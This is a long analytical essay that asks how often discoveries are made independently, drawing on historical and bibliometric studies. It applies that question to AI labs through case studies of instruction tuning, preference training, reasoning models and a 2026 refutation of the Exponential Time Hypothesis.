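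More recent work disputes the Poisson fit. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four collections of multiples, including Merton's and Simonton's, and found that all four had more discoveries made by large numbers of people than a Poisson distribution predicts. They concluded that the discoveries were not independent. They built one of the collections by taking 12,564 influential papers and grouping those that had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. This is a loose definition of a multiple. One of their examples is the structure of DNA. They say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

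A long tail also appears when discoveries are independent but some ideas attract far more searchers than others, so it doesn't prove that discoveries depend on one another. There is some evidence that searchers are spread this unevenly. Clancy concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less so for the rest. Simonton (2012) notes in *Assessing Scientific Creativity* that researchers are more likely to find that a colleague has anticipated them in fields, such as physics, where scientists largely agree about what counts as a contribution.

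Differences between ideas can make both multiples and missed ideas more common. Suppose half of all ideas average 1.9 discoverers and the other half 0.1, which keeps the overall average at one. Multiples then rise from 42% of all discoveries to 60%, and the share of ideas that nobody finds rises from 37% to 53%.

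## How often discoveries have more than one discoverer

Sociologists compiled lists of "multiples", discoveries made independently by more than one person, to argue that discoveries depend more on the state of knowledge than on any particular discoverer. If that holds for AI, a lab that finds something important should expect its rivals to find it too. But these lists can't show how common multiples are. Estimates range from 0.02% to more than 50%, mostly because researchers counted very different things.

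### The lists

Ogburn and Thomas published 148 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, mostly from histories of science. Four astronomers discovered sunspots independently around 1611, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. By 1961 Merton had collected 264 cases. He argued that multiple discovery is normal in science and that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. Laws (2013) notes in *Who Invented the Transistor?* that Merton traced the idea back to Francis Bacon.

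Merton also thought many discoveries that seem to have had one discoverer would have had more if news of the first discovery had not stopped others' work, which makes the claim hard to test.

Lemley (2011), a law professor at Stanford, applied the same view to patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. Patent law exists to encourage inventions that other people in the field wouldn't have made. Lemley argued that hardly any such inventions exist, because two or more teams working independently produce almost every significant technology at about the same time. For example, at least eight Americans worked on steamboats, and different states granted patents to different claimants before the US Constitution took effect.

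Lemley gives several reasons to expect discoveries to have more than one discoverer. When customers suddenly want something new, many firms try to supply it. When a component such as a battery becomes much cheaper, designs that need it become practical for everyone at once. Inventors also build on the same earlier steps and the same knowledge of physics and chemistry. Lemley adds that discoveries with truly only one discoverer often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. If an AI advance comes about that way, rival developers can't be expected to make it independently.

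Lemley's evidence doesn't show that almost all inventions have more than one inventor. According to Lemley, Ogburn and Thomas found that inventors only rarely had an idea nobody else developed. But Ogburn and Thomas collected only cases of multiple discovery, so they couldn't have found how rare single discoveries are. Their 148 cases would be most discoveries if there were 200 in total, but a tiny fraction if there were a million. Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits target independent inventors rather than copiers. But people sue over a small and unusual set of patents, those that somebody else is already using profitably, so this doesn't give a rate for inventions in general.

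The lists also group discoveries made decades apart. Ogburn and Thomas grouped Gregor Mendel, who published his work on heredity in the 1860s, with three botanists who rediscovered it in 1900. They paired Immanuel Kant's 1755 account of how the solar system formed with the one that Pierre-Simon Laplace gave in 1796. These cases show that more than one person could have the idea, but a lab whose rivals needed 35 years to catch up would still have a very long lead.

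### Studies that measure a rate

To measure the rate of multiple discovery, researchers have to choose a set of discoveries without regard to how many people made them, then look for those that were made more than once. The economist Matt Clancy has reviewed several attempts to do this.

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, and 16% said it had happened more than once. When Hagstrom asked how much they worried about their current project, 1.2% answered that somebody had already beaten them to it. Clancy assumes that people are, on average, halfway through a project when surveyed, so the risk over a whole project should be about twice as high, roughly 2.5%. A scientist who runs that risk on each of 40 projects has a 64% chance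 of being beaten at least once, which is close to the 63% who said this had happened to them.

Painter and co-authors looked for new technical terms in articles on evolutionary medicine published from 2007 to 2011. A new term usually meant that somebody had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. The rate of independent discovery is probably lower, since the same author may have written both papers. Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is plausible here too.

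The best data come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The structure stays hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive's dates to find races, in which two teams deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before either could see the other's work.

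In one such race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before its rivals at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure first, on March 27, 2013. The Leiden team deposited its own a week later, probably unaware that it had a competitor. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races in structural biology between 1999 and 2017. About 5% of the 67,297 projects in their data were in a race, and a team's chance of losing one was about 3%. An earlier version of the study put the share of proteins with more than one independent discoverer at 2.9%. Structural biologists expect far more competition. The 822 who were surveyed guessed, on average, that there was a 27% chance a rival would publish first while their paper was under review. People in a competitive field can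 evidently overestimate how close behind their rivals are, so relying on what AI researchers believe about their own rivals would be unwise.

Michaël Bikard used citations to find discoveries with more than one discoverer. If later papers often cite the same two papers together in one set of brackets, the citing scientists probably regard the two as one discovery. He found 10,927 such pairs among the 29.3 million mostly biomedical papers in PubMed. That is about one pair for every 2,700 papers, but the true rate must be higher. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and Bikard needed the full text of at least three papers that cited both, so a great many papers could not qualify. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses races in which the winner took most of the citations or the loser gave up.

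Patent disputes give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if somebody else applied sooner. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had made it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every decision involved a real multiple discovery, they would make up only about 0.02% of the 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years.

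Interferences probably miss most multiples. An inventor who hears that a rival is ahead may never apply, and two people can describe similar inventions differently enough to avoid a dispute. Examiners' rejections capture more multiples. Of 1.4 million patents issued from 1999 to 2007, examiners cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017. Many applicants get around such a rejection by narrowing their claims, so Clancy estimates that people reinvented at most 8% of patented inventions over a decade.

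Even some of that 8% may be imitation. When the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted them, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15%. Most of the overlap therefore came from inventors who had some way of knowing about the earlier work.

### What happens to an abandoned idea

These rates suggest that when a scientist gives up on an idea, often nobody else will publish it soon. Clancy assumes that the chance of somebody else publishing it is 2% or 3% in any year. At 2%, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 3%, it is 0.97²⁰, or 54%.

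The calculation assumes that the annual chance stays the same, but it might rise as later discoveries make the idea easier to find, or fall as researchers lose interest. The calculation also treats a risk of 2 to 3% per project as a risk per year. If a project takes two years, the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years rises to 74 to 82%.

The structural biology figure suggests a correction in the opposite direction, because it covers only the few months when a finished structure is hidden. A 3% risk every four months amounts to almost 9% a year. At that rate, an idea has only a 16% chance of going unfound for 20 years. The studies all give a figure of about 3%, but over different periods, and the forecast depends heavily on which period is used.

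### Ideas that people know will matter

The calculation's most serious fault is that it treats all ideas alike. Scientists don't choose their projects at random. In a companion study that Clancy describes, the two economists who studied the protein races predicted how many citations each structure would bring, using only facts available before anyone began work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers about it already existed. Proteins with better prospects attracted more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

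Stein (2021) reports that teams also finish the more promising structures faster, but the quality of their work is lower. Both effects are weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, so competition is probably the cause. A crowded field therefore has more discoverers, and each team also hurries.

Other evidence fits this pattern. In structural biology, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Among the scientists Hagstrom surveyed, those whose work was cited more were more likely to have lost a race, even after he allowed for how many papers they had written. Patent examiners are also more likely to cite a valuable patent than an ordinary one when they reject a later application.

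Nobody has measured the rate of rediscovery for the most important ideas alone. Clancy suggests 10% a year as an illustration, which would leave a 12% chance that an idea goes unfound for 20 years. On this view, people would find the most important ideas again if they were lost, but many lesser ideas would stay lost.

For a lab, though, it matters less whether a rival would eventually find an idea than how soon. The same annual chances look much less reassuring when one works out the wait:

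| Annual chance that somebody else finds the idea | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | about 690 years |
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 75% | practically zero | 6 months |

If other researchers have a 10% chance each year of independently finding an idea, which is high by historical standards, its discoverer still has an even chance of being the only one to have it for more than six years. For a rival to have an even chance of matching it within six months, the annual chance would have to be 75%. Rates that high may well exist in the most crowded parts of AI, but none of these studies found a rate close to that.

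### Potter's count of major inventions

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to measure the rate for major inventions directly. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, took the roughly 190 inventions on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions that date from between 1800 and 1970. He looked for other people who had worked on each one independently and sorted their efforts into three grades:

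- Some people described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926 but probably never built one.
- Some made a serious attempt and failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, the approach with which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.
- Some succeeded or came close. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle both built working jet engines in the 1930s.

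Potter found more than one success or near-success for 72 of the inventions (38%). For another 33 (17%), the only other efforts were descriptions or failed attempts. For the remaining 85 (45%), he found no independent effort of any kind.

So the rate for major inventions is more than ten times the 2 to 3% for ordinary papers, but well below Lemley's "almost all". Both figures could be off. Potter tried to exclude copying, as when Thomas Hancock began work on vulcanized rubber after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but he couldn't always tell who had known about whom. On the other hand, historians write less about people who failed, so some of the 85 probably had unrecorded rivals.

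Potter set no limit on how far apart in time the efforts could be. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, 28 years before Samuel Morse began work on one. In other cases the gap was short. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built an integrated circuit in September 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor wrote down a more practical design in January 1959. The firms fought over the patents for years, though they agreed in 1966 to share licences, and IEEE Spectrum treats the two inventions as independent. Of the cases here, this one probably fits the crowded-field argument best, because engineers across the industry knew that wiring thousands of separate components together was becoming impractical, several companies were working on the problem, and the lead was about four months.

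The share of inventions with multiple efforts stayed roughly level from 1800 to 1970, and the share with several successes may even have fallen in the 20th century. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more searchers produce more multiple discoveries, because the number of scientists and engineers grew enormously over that time. One possible explanation is that news also travelled faster, so more runners-up gave up before they finished.

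A follow-up study offers some support for this explanation. Potter asked Anthropic's Claude to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. In the results, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, the wait between possible and actual invention shrank over time. Of the 30 inventions that came more than a century after they were plausible, 29 date from before 1900. Of the 60 inventions from 1900 or later, three quarters arrived within ten years of when Claude thought they became straightforward. Electronic inventions had the shortest waits of any category. Potter isn't certain the dates are accurate, but if they are roughly right, inventors were acting on opportunities sooner even though the share of multiples wasn't rising.

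Potter and Clancy disagree a little about ideas that turn out to be important only in retrospect. Clancy thinks these are the fragile ones because few people are looking for them, so if the one scientist on the topic gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else succeeds. Potter replies that Wikipedia's timeline includes such cases, electrical induction among them, and that the overall rate of multiples is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence unless somebody sorts the inventions by how important they looked beforehand. Even sorting wouldn't account for ideas nobody has found, since they can't appear on a list of historic inventions.

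Which rate of multiple discovery applies to powerful AI depends on whether people will recognise the route to it in advance, as Christiano expects and Yudkowsky doubts. If they do, the high rates for promising ideas apply; otherwise, the rate may be closer to the one for ordinary papers.

### When scientists lose contact

Different inventors find the same thing because they know many of the same things, which narrows a very large search. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) repeats Clancy's calculation of the search's size. Wikipedia lists 272 named equations that describe regularities in nature. If a technology can use or not use each regularity, there are 2²⁷² combinations, more than some estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Two teams picking combinations at random would almost never pick the same one. But each bit of information they share rules out half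 the possibilities, so twenty shared bits narrow the search about a millionfold.

If shared knowledge leads researchers to similar work, their work should become less similar when they stop sharing it. The First World War provided a test, because scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger measured how closely the titles of each country's scientific papers resembled the five most similar titles from the same side and from the enemy's. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as to other American ones. Clancy reports that this similarity then declined steadily until the war ended. Afterwards the two sides' papers stopped diverging, but they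 didn't fully converge again.

The war may also have pushed research apart because each side had its own shortages and military problems to solve. Similar titles are only a rough sign that two people are making the same discovery. But the decline began as soon as contact was cut, and it stopped when the journals began arriving again, as one would expect if contact had kept the two sides on the same topics.

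The Cold War separation lasted much longer. In Moscow, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov built a school that attracted gifted students for four decades. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians did far less work in that school's specialities than expected for the size of their community. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague. No one he had asked in America could help, but Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

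Americans began citing Soviet papers much more once contact resumed. Yet American mathematicians' total output and the citations to it hardly changed, which is odd if they had been missing many of the most important ideas. Clancy suggests that the biggest ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that people on both sides found them. Researchers on both sides did make some of the same discoveries. Stephen Cook in Toronto published the founding theorem about NP-complete problems, a large family of problems that are all equally hard in a precise sense, in 1971, and Leonid Levin published an equivalent result in Moscow in 1973. But linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources, took eight years to appear on both sides, even though both badly needed it. Leonid Kantorovich worked out the basics in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it independently in the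 United States in 1947.

### What carries over to AI labs

Frontier labs resemble structural biologists in that their projects are expensive and their results are easy to imitate. Hill and Stein cite historians who attribute structural biologists' unusual secrecy to these two traits. But a biologist can choose among tens of thousands of proteins, while frontier labs mostly want the same few things, such as cheaper training and better reasoning. That should make multiples much more common in AI than the 3% in structural biology. Part of the comparison counts against Christiano, though, because only a handful of labs can afford the largest AI experiments, while a popular protein can attract university groups from all over the world.

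Historians also look for cases where two people had the same idea, but a lab loses its lead as soon as a rival gets equally good results by any method. For example, Lemley argues that James Watt's broad patent pushed competitors to look for designs that avoided it, and that one of those designs eventually made steam engines practical. A count of people who invented Watt's engine would leave out those competitors. So the rates in these studies probably understate how often rivals can match a capability, even if they accurately measure how often people have the same idea.

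The rewards for coming second also differ between AI labs and ordinary science. A scientist who learns that somebody else has published a result usually has little reason to continue, and a patent can stop the runner-up from using an invention. Bikard, writing in INSEAD Knowledge, notes that science can share credit among several teams, whereas the patent system has to choose one. An AI lab that keeps a method secret gets no patent on it, so a rival that finds the method a few months later can use it freely. The rival will also want to finish the work even if it knows it will come second, because customers care how good a model is, not who thought of the technique. This removes one of the main reasons multiples are rare in ordinary science, which is that runners-up drop out.

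Frontier labs have so much staff, reading and hardware in common that they are more like scientists before the First World War than during it. As long as that continues, they should keep working on similar problems and finding similar answers. But the wartime evidence is a warning that this could change. The labs now publish far less about their methods than they did when Google released the transformer design. If staff also stopped moving between them, or if governments cut off contact between American and Chinese researchers, the labs' research would probably diverge. Leads might then get longer without any lab becoming better at research. The divergence would be slower than in 1914, since anyone can still test a rival's public products and see what is possible.

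If small improvements rarely have more than one discoverer, each lab will know many tricks that none of its rivals have found. One trick that makes training 1% cheaper hardly matters, but 100 of them together make it about 2.7 times cheaper. Rivals will have tricks of their own, so most of the advantage should cancel out between labs of similar size and skill. But a lab that finds tricks much faster than the others could build a substantial lead without making a discovery major enough for a historian to list.

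## Instruction tuning, reasoning models and other near-simultaneous advances

Several times since 2021, AI labs have reached the same advance within months of each other. These cases support Christiano only if rivals were already close when the first lab announced its result. If the rivals started after the announcement, the first lab could have stayed ahead for longer by keeping quiet. Publication dates alone don't show which happened, so judging each case also requires evidence of what the labs were doing before the announcement.

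### Tuning on collections of tasks

GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many tasks if the user showed it a few worked examples, but it often did much worse from a description alone. It was trained to continue text, so it might respond to a question by writing another question. Instruction tuning fixes much of this. Developers train the language model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, and it then follows instructions for tasks it was not trained on.

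Mishra and colleagues tried this in April 2021 in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. They collected the instructions that the creators of nine datasets had written for paid crowd workers and split them into 61 narrow tasks, such as writing a question or writing a wrong answer to one. They called the collection Natural Instructions and used it to train BART, a small model with 140 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With instructions, the model did 19% better on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

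Mishra and colleagues believed they were the first to show such a benefit, but two other groups posted related papers the same month. One tuned a model on datasets rewritten as yes-or-no questions, and the other showed that training a model on a collection of tasks helps it learn new ones from a few examples.

Google followed on September 3 with a model almost 1,000 times as large. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on them to produce FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and left the type they were testing out of the tuning, so the version they tested on translation had not been tuned on any translation. When neither model was given examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten of them, FLAN without examples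 also beat GPT-3 with examples. The instructions mattered, because models tuned on the same tasks without them did substantially worse.

BigScience, an open research collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face, posted its own version on October 15. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) described T0, a model tuned on a similar mixture and tested on four types of task withheld from training. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with a sixteenth as many parameters. Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions wrote the instructions, and the organizers encouraged them to vary their style. Training on more phrasings per dataset raised the typical score and made the model less sensitive to wording.

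FLAN and T0 are the same idea, and the two teams seem to have reached it largely independently. T0 needed instructions from 36 people and appeared six weeks after Google's paper, so work on it had almost certainly begun before that paper came out. Sanh and colleagues also describe Google's study as concurrent work. But the teams were connected. Sanh and colleagues started from a version of Google's T5 model that Brian Lester, one of FLAN's authors, had helped to adapt. Colin Raffel, a senior member of the T0 team, had led the original work on T5 at Google. Wei and colleagues thanked Ellie Pavlick of Brown University for advice on the design of their study, and Pavlick wrote a paper on prompts that same year with Albert Webson, who co-led T0. Kang and Bekkers found more parallel inventions among engineers with contacts like these.

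Both teams also built on the same earlier work. Google's T5 project had shown in 2019 that one model could handle many language tasks if researchers rewrote each task as text input and text output. GPT-3 had made it normal to state a task in plain language. Google and Hugging Face each maintained a public library of datasets in a common format, so nobody had to collect the tasks from scratch. The remaining step took little compute. Tuning FLAN took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and added less than 2% to the number of training steps. This was an easy advance in a crowded field, so Christiano would expect several teams to find it at about the same time.

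When Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the models got worse at tasks they hadn't been trained on. A lab without a large model might have seen the same result and given up on the method. But instruction tuning worked for T0, which had 11 billion parameters and a different type of network, and it had already worked for BART, which was a tiny fraction of that size. A small team that varied the design a little could still have discovered that the method worked.

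Mishra and colleagues were four and a half months ahead of Google, which was six weeks ahead of BigScience. We can't tell from these gaps how long a secretive lab could have kept the method to itself, because all three groups published their work.

### Training on human preferences

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on January 27, 2022. It had a similar purpose but was trained on people's judgments rather than existing datasets. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores any answer. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), so a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Finally,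 OpenAI trained the language model to write high-scoring answers using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on Google's FLAN and BigScience's T0 collections for comparison, and the contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to each of these versions nearly four times out of five. Those public collections were largely tasks with short, definite answers, such as classifying a sentence, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. Google and BigScience had therefore reached the same general idea as OpenAI but had not matched its product.

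OpenAI published last of the four groups but may have been first to have a working model. It said customers had been testing its instruction-following models for more than a year, so they had the models before Mishra and colleagues posted their paper. The earliest of these models learned only from answers people had written, not from rankings. DeepMind and Anthropic published language models trained on human preferences in March and April 2022. OpenAI therefore had some form of the product to itself for more than a year, but perhaps had the complete method to itself for only a few months.

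These labs weren't independent of each other either. Paul Christiano led a 2017 study by OpenAI and DeepMind that used people's comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and he later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Dario Amodei also worked on the 2017 study, then left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Anthropic trained its own assistant on preferences, continuing research that some of its staff had helped start.

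### Reasoning models

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. OpenAI tested it on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, the company's previous model, got about a tenth of the questions right, while o1 got 74%. Customers could at first use only a weaker version, o1-preview, which scored 45%.

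Five other labs released reasoning models within six months:

| Date | Lab and model | Weeks after o1 | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview and o1 | – | 45% and 74% |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 10 | 53% |
| November 28, 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 | 50% |
| December 19, 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 73% (January version) |
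| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 19 | 80% |
| January 20, 2025 | Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | 19 | 78% |
| February 24, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 61% |

OpenAI led DeepSeek by about ten weeks with the model it had released and by about four months with the better model it had described. On December 20, a month before DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's September result, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 97% on the same exam, well above that result.

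The labs that published their methods used reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The program can compare a mathematics answer with the known one or run code against its tests, so people don't have to rank the answers. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every step of the right answers more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely.

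If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, there is no difference to learn from. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve hard problems occasionally. Several labs' ordinary models had all reached roughly that level by 2024, which helps to explain why these labs succeeded with the method at about the same time.

DeepSeek showed that little besides reinforcement learning was needed to train a reasoning model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, with no human-written reasoning to imitate. The model was rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 16% to 71% during training, and that its chains of reasoning grew longer without any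 reward for length. They were also hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples, including about 800,000 that were largely the model's own best answers. It later put the cost of the reasoning training at about $294,000, not counting the base model, which cost several million dollars.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described its reasoning model k1.5 in the same week. Moonshot let the model reason for up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and penalised needlessly long answers. It did not use two techniques that many outsiders had expected o1 to rely on: searching a tree of possible next steps, and training a separate model to grade each step. DeepSeek had tried both and reported little success. The two companies separately found that the simpler approach was enough, but both already knew that OpenAI had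 got something similar to work.

### Who was working on reasoning before o1

The main idea was public long before o1. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning and the developers train it on the attempts that end in the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites STaR and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 among its predecessors. DeepSeek had posted DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in August 2024, a month before o1, and had trained it with reinforcement learning on whether a proof-checking program accepted its proofs. In February 2024 the company had published its method of comparing answers within a group.

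Other labs were close too. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that it had reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, partly with a system that learned by reinforcement from machine-checked proofs. In August, Alibaba released a mathematics model trained with DeepSeek's group method, with correct answers as part of the reward. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, introducing its podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, called combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail for many leading AI labs".

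The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Claude had been producing some hidden thinking for several months before o1. That shows Anthropic was interested in having its model reason before answering, but a developer can get this kind of text by asking a model for it, without reinforcement learning.

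Moonshot is the best example of a lab that knew about long reasoning but didn't pursue it at first. Flood Sung, a researcher who worked on k1.5, wrote in January 2025 that one of the company's founders had tested the idea more than a year earlier. In that test, a small model did very well at arithmetic after training on long worked solutions. Moonshot worked on other things, mainly because long answers are expensive to generate, and returned to the idea after OpenAI released o1.

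OpenAI gave its rivals a good deal of help. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time to think. It explained that the model learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck, and it published o1-preview's complete reasoning on several problems. It did not reveal the learning algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for this, since the full chains would have been useful for training other models, a technique called distillation.

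Rivals therefore already had most of the ingredients. They learned from OpenAI that this particular combination was worth a large investment, which is useful to know when a lab has dozens of plausible ideas and can scale up only a few. If OpenAI had said nothing, DeepSeek and Google would probably still have developed similar models, since both were already training systems on checkable answers, but they might have taken much longer than ten weeks.

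OpenAI's lead was also longer than it looked from outside. In November 2023 Reuters reported that the company had a project called Q* that could solve some school-level mathematics problems, and that some staff thought it might be a breakthrough. If Q* was an early form of o1, as later reporting suggested, OpenAI had about a year's start on DeepSeek's preview. That was long enough to matter, although rivals could also learn about the project from the Reuters report.

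Reasoning models are evidence against Christiano's expectation that the improvements left in a crowded field would be small and laborious. This improvement was large by Ho's estimate, and DeepSeek spent relatively little on the final training of its version. But reasoning models mostly support the crowded-field argument's claim that rivals make advances at nearly the same time, since five rivals had the improvement within six months.

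By 2026 few people treat reasoning models as a separate category, because the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reason before they answer. Developers use the same kind of training for other work that a program can check, including long software tasks and machine-checked proofs. No lab has the basic method to itself any more, though a lab can still do it better than others with more compute, harder problems or more reliable ways of checking answers.

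### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 two labs' models solved the same famous problem in theoretical computer science. The problem concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a given value. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but their running times still had the form 2^(*cn*), with *c* a fixed number below 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that *c* can't be lowered all the way to zero. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

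OpenAI announced on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm replaces the fixed *c* with a quantity proportional to log log *n*/√(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero very slowly as the puzzle grows. With logarithms to base 2, the ratio is 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which includes every puzzle that could fit in a computer. The result matters for theory, but it won't help anyone solve practical puzzles faster.

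Anthropic posted its own refutation within about a day. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The two labs proved nearly the same theorem. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists, and OpenAI's covers versions of the puzzle with any fixed number of variables per condition. Anthropic describes the discoveries as independent and concurrent. The October 16 date comes from Anthropic itself, and credit for such results can be contentious, as it was for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September. But if the date is right, Anthropic's model had produced its algorithm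 ten days before OpenAI announced anything.

It is harder to say which lab was ahead, or by how much. OpenAI dated its preprint October 25, but its model may have found the proof days or weeks earlier. The short gap between the two publications is also weaker evidence of a close race than it seems, because a lab with a finished result will hurry to publish once a rival announces the same thing. Anthropic might have spent another month on its paper if OpenAI had not announced first.

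This proof differs from instruction tuning and reasoning models because neither lab learned from it how to build a better AI, but it is evidence about how capable the labs' unreleased models were. Suppose a model can find such a proof only above a certain level of ability, and each lab tries each new model on the famous open problems. A lab that was a year ahead would then have solved this one about a year before the other. Two solutions in the same month suggest that the labs were close, at least in mathematics. The inference is weaker if one of them did not try the problem until that autumn.

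The record of human researchers is less favorable to Christiano. Fortnow reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler version of the proof within two days of OpenAI's announcement. A month later, Cook (2026) described an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. A proof that people could simplify so quickly had probably been within human reach for some time, yet specialists had missed it for 27 years. Most of them thought the hypothesis was true and assumed it in their work, so few were trying hard to refute it. Byrnes suggested that an important idea might be short and still go unfound, and this refutation is a much better example than the Riemann hypothesis, whose first proof was enormous. New searchers that didn't depend on human researchers' sense of what was worth trying found the refutation that a large and able community had missed.

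### Advances that stayed with one lab

People remember near-ties because they make good stories, so a collection of them, like Ogburn and Thomas's list, can't show how often ties happen. OpenAI's announcement of October 26 included two other discoveries, one about the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and one about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. A fair count would cover everything either lab announced that autumn, including those two discoveries, and record how much of it the other lab had also found.

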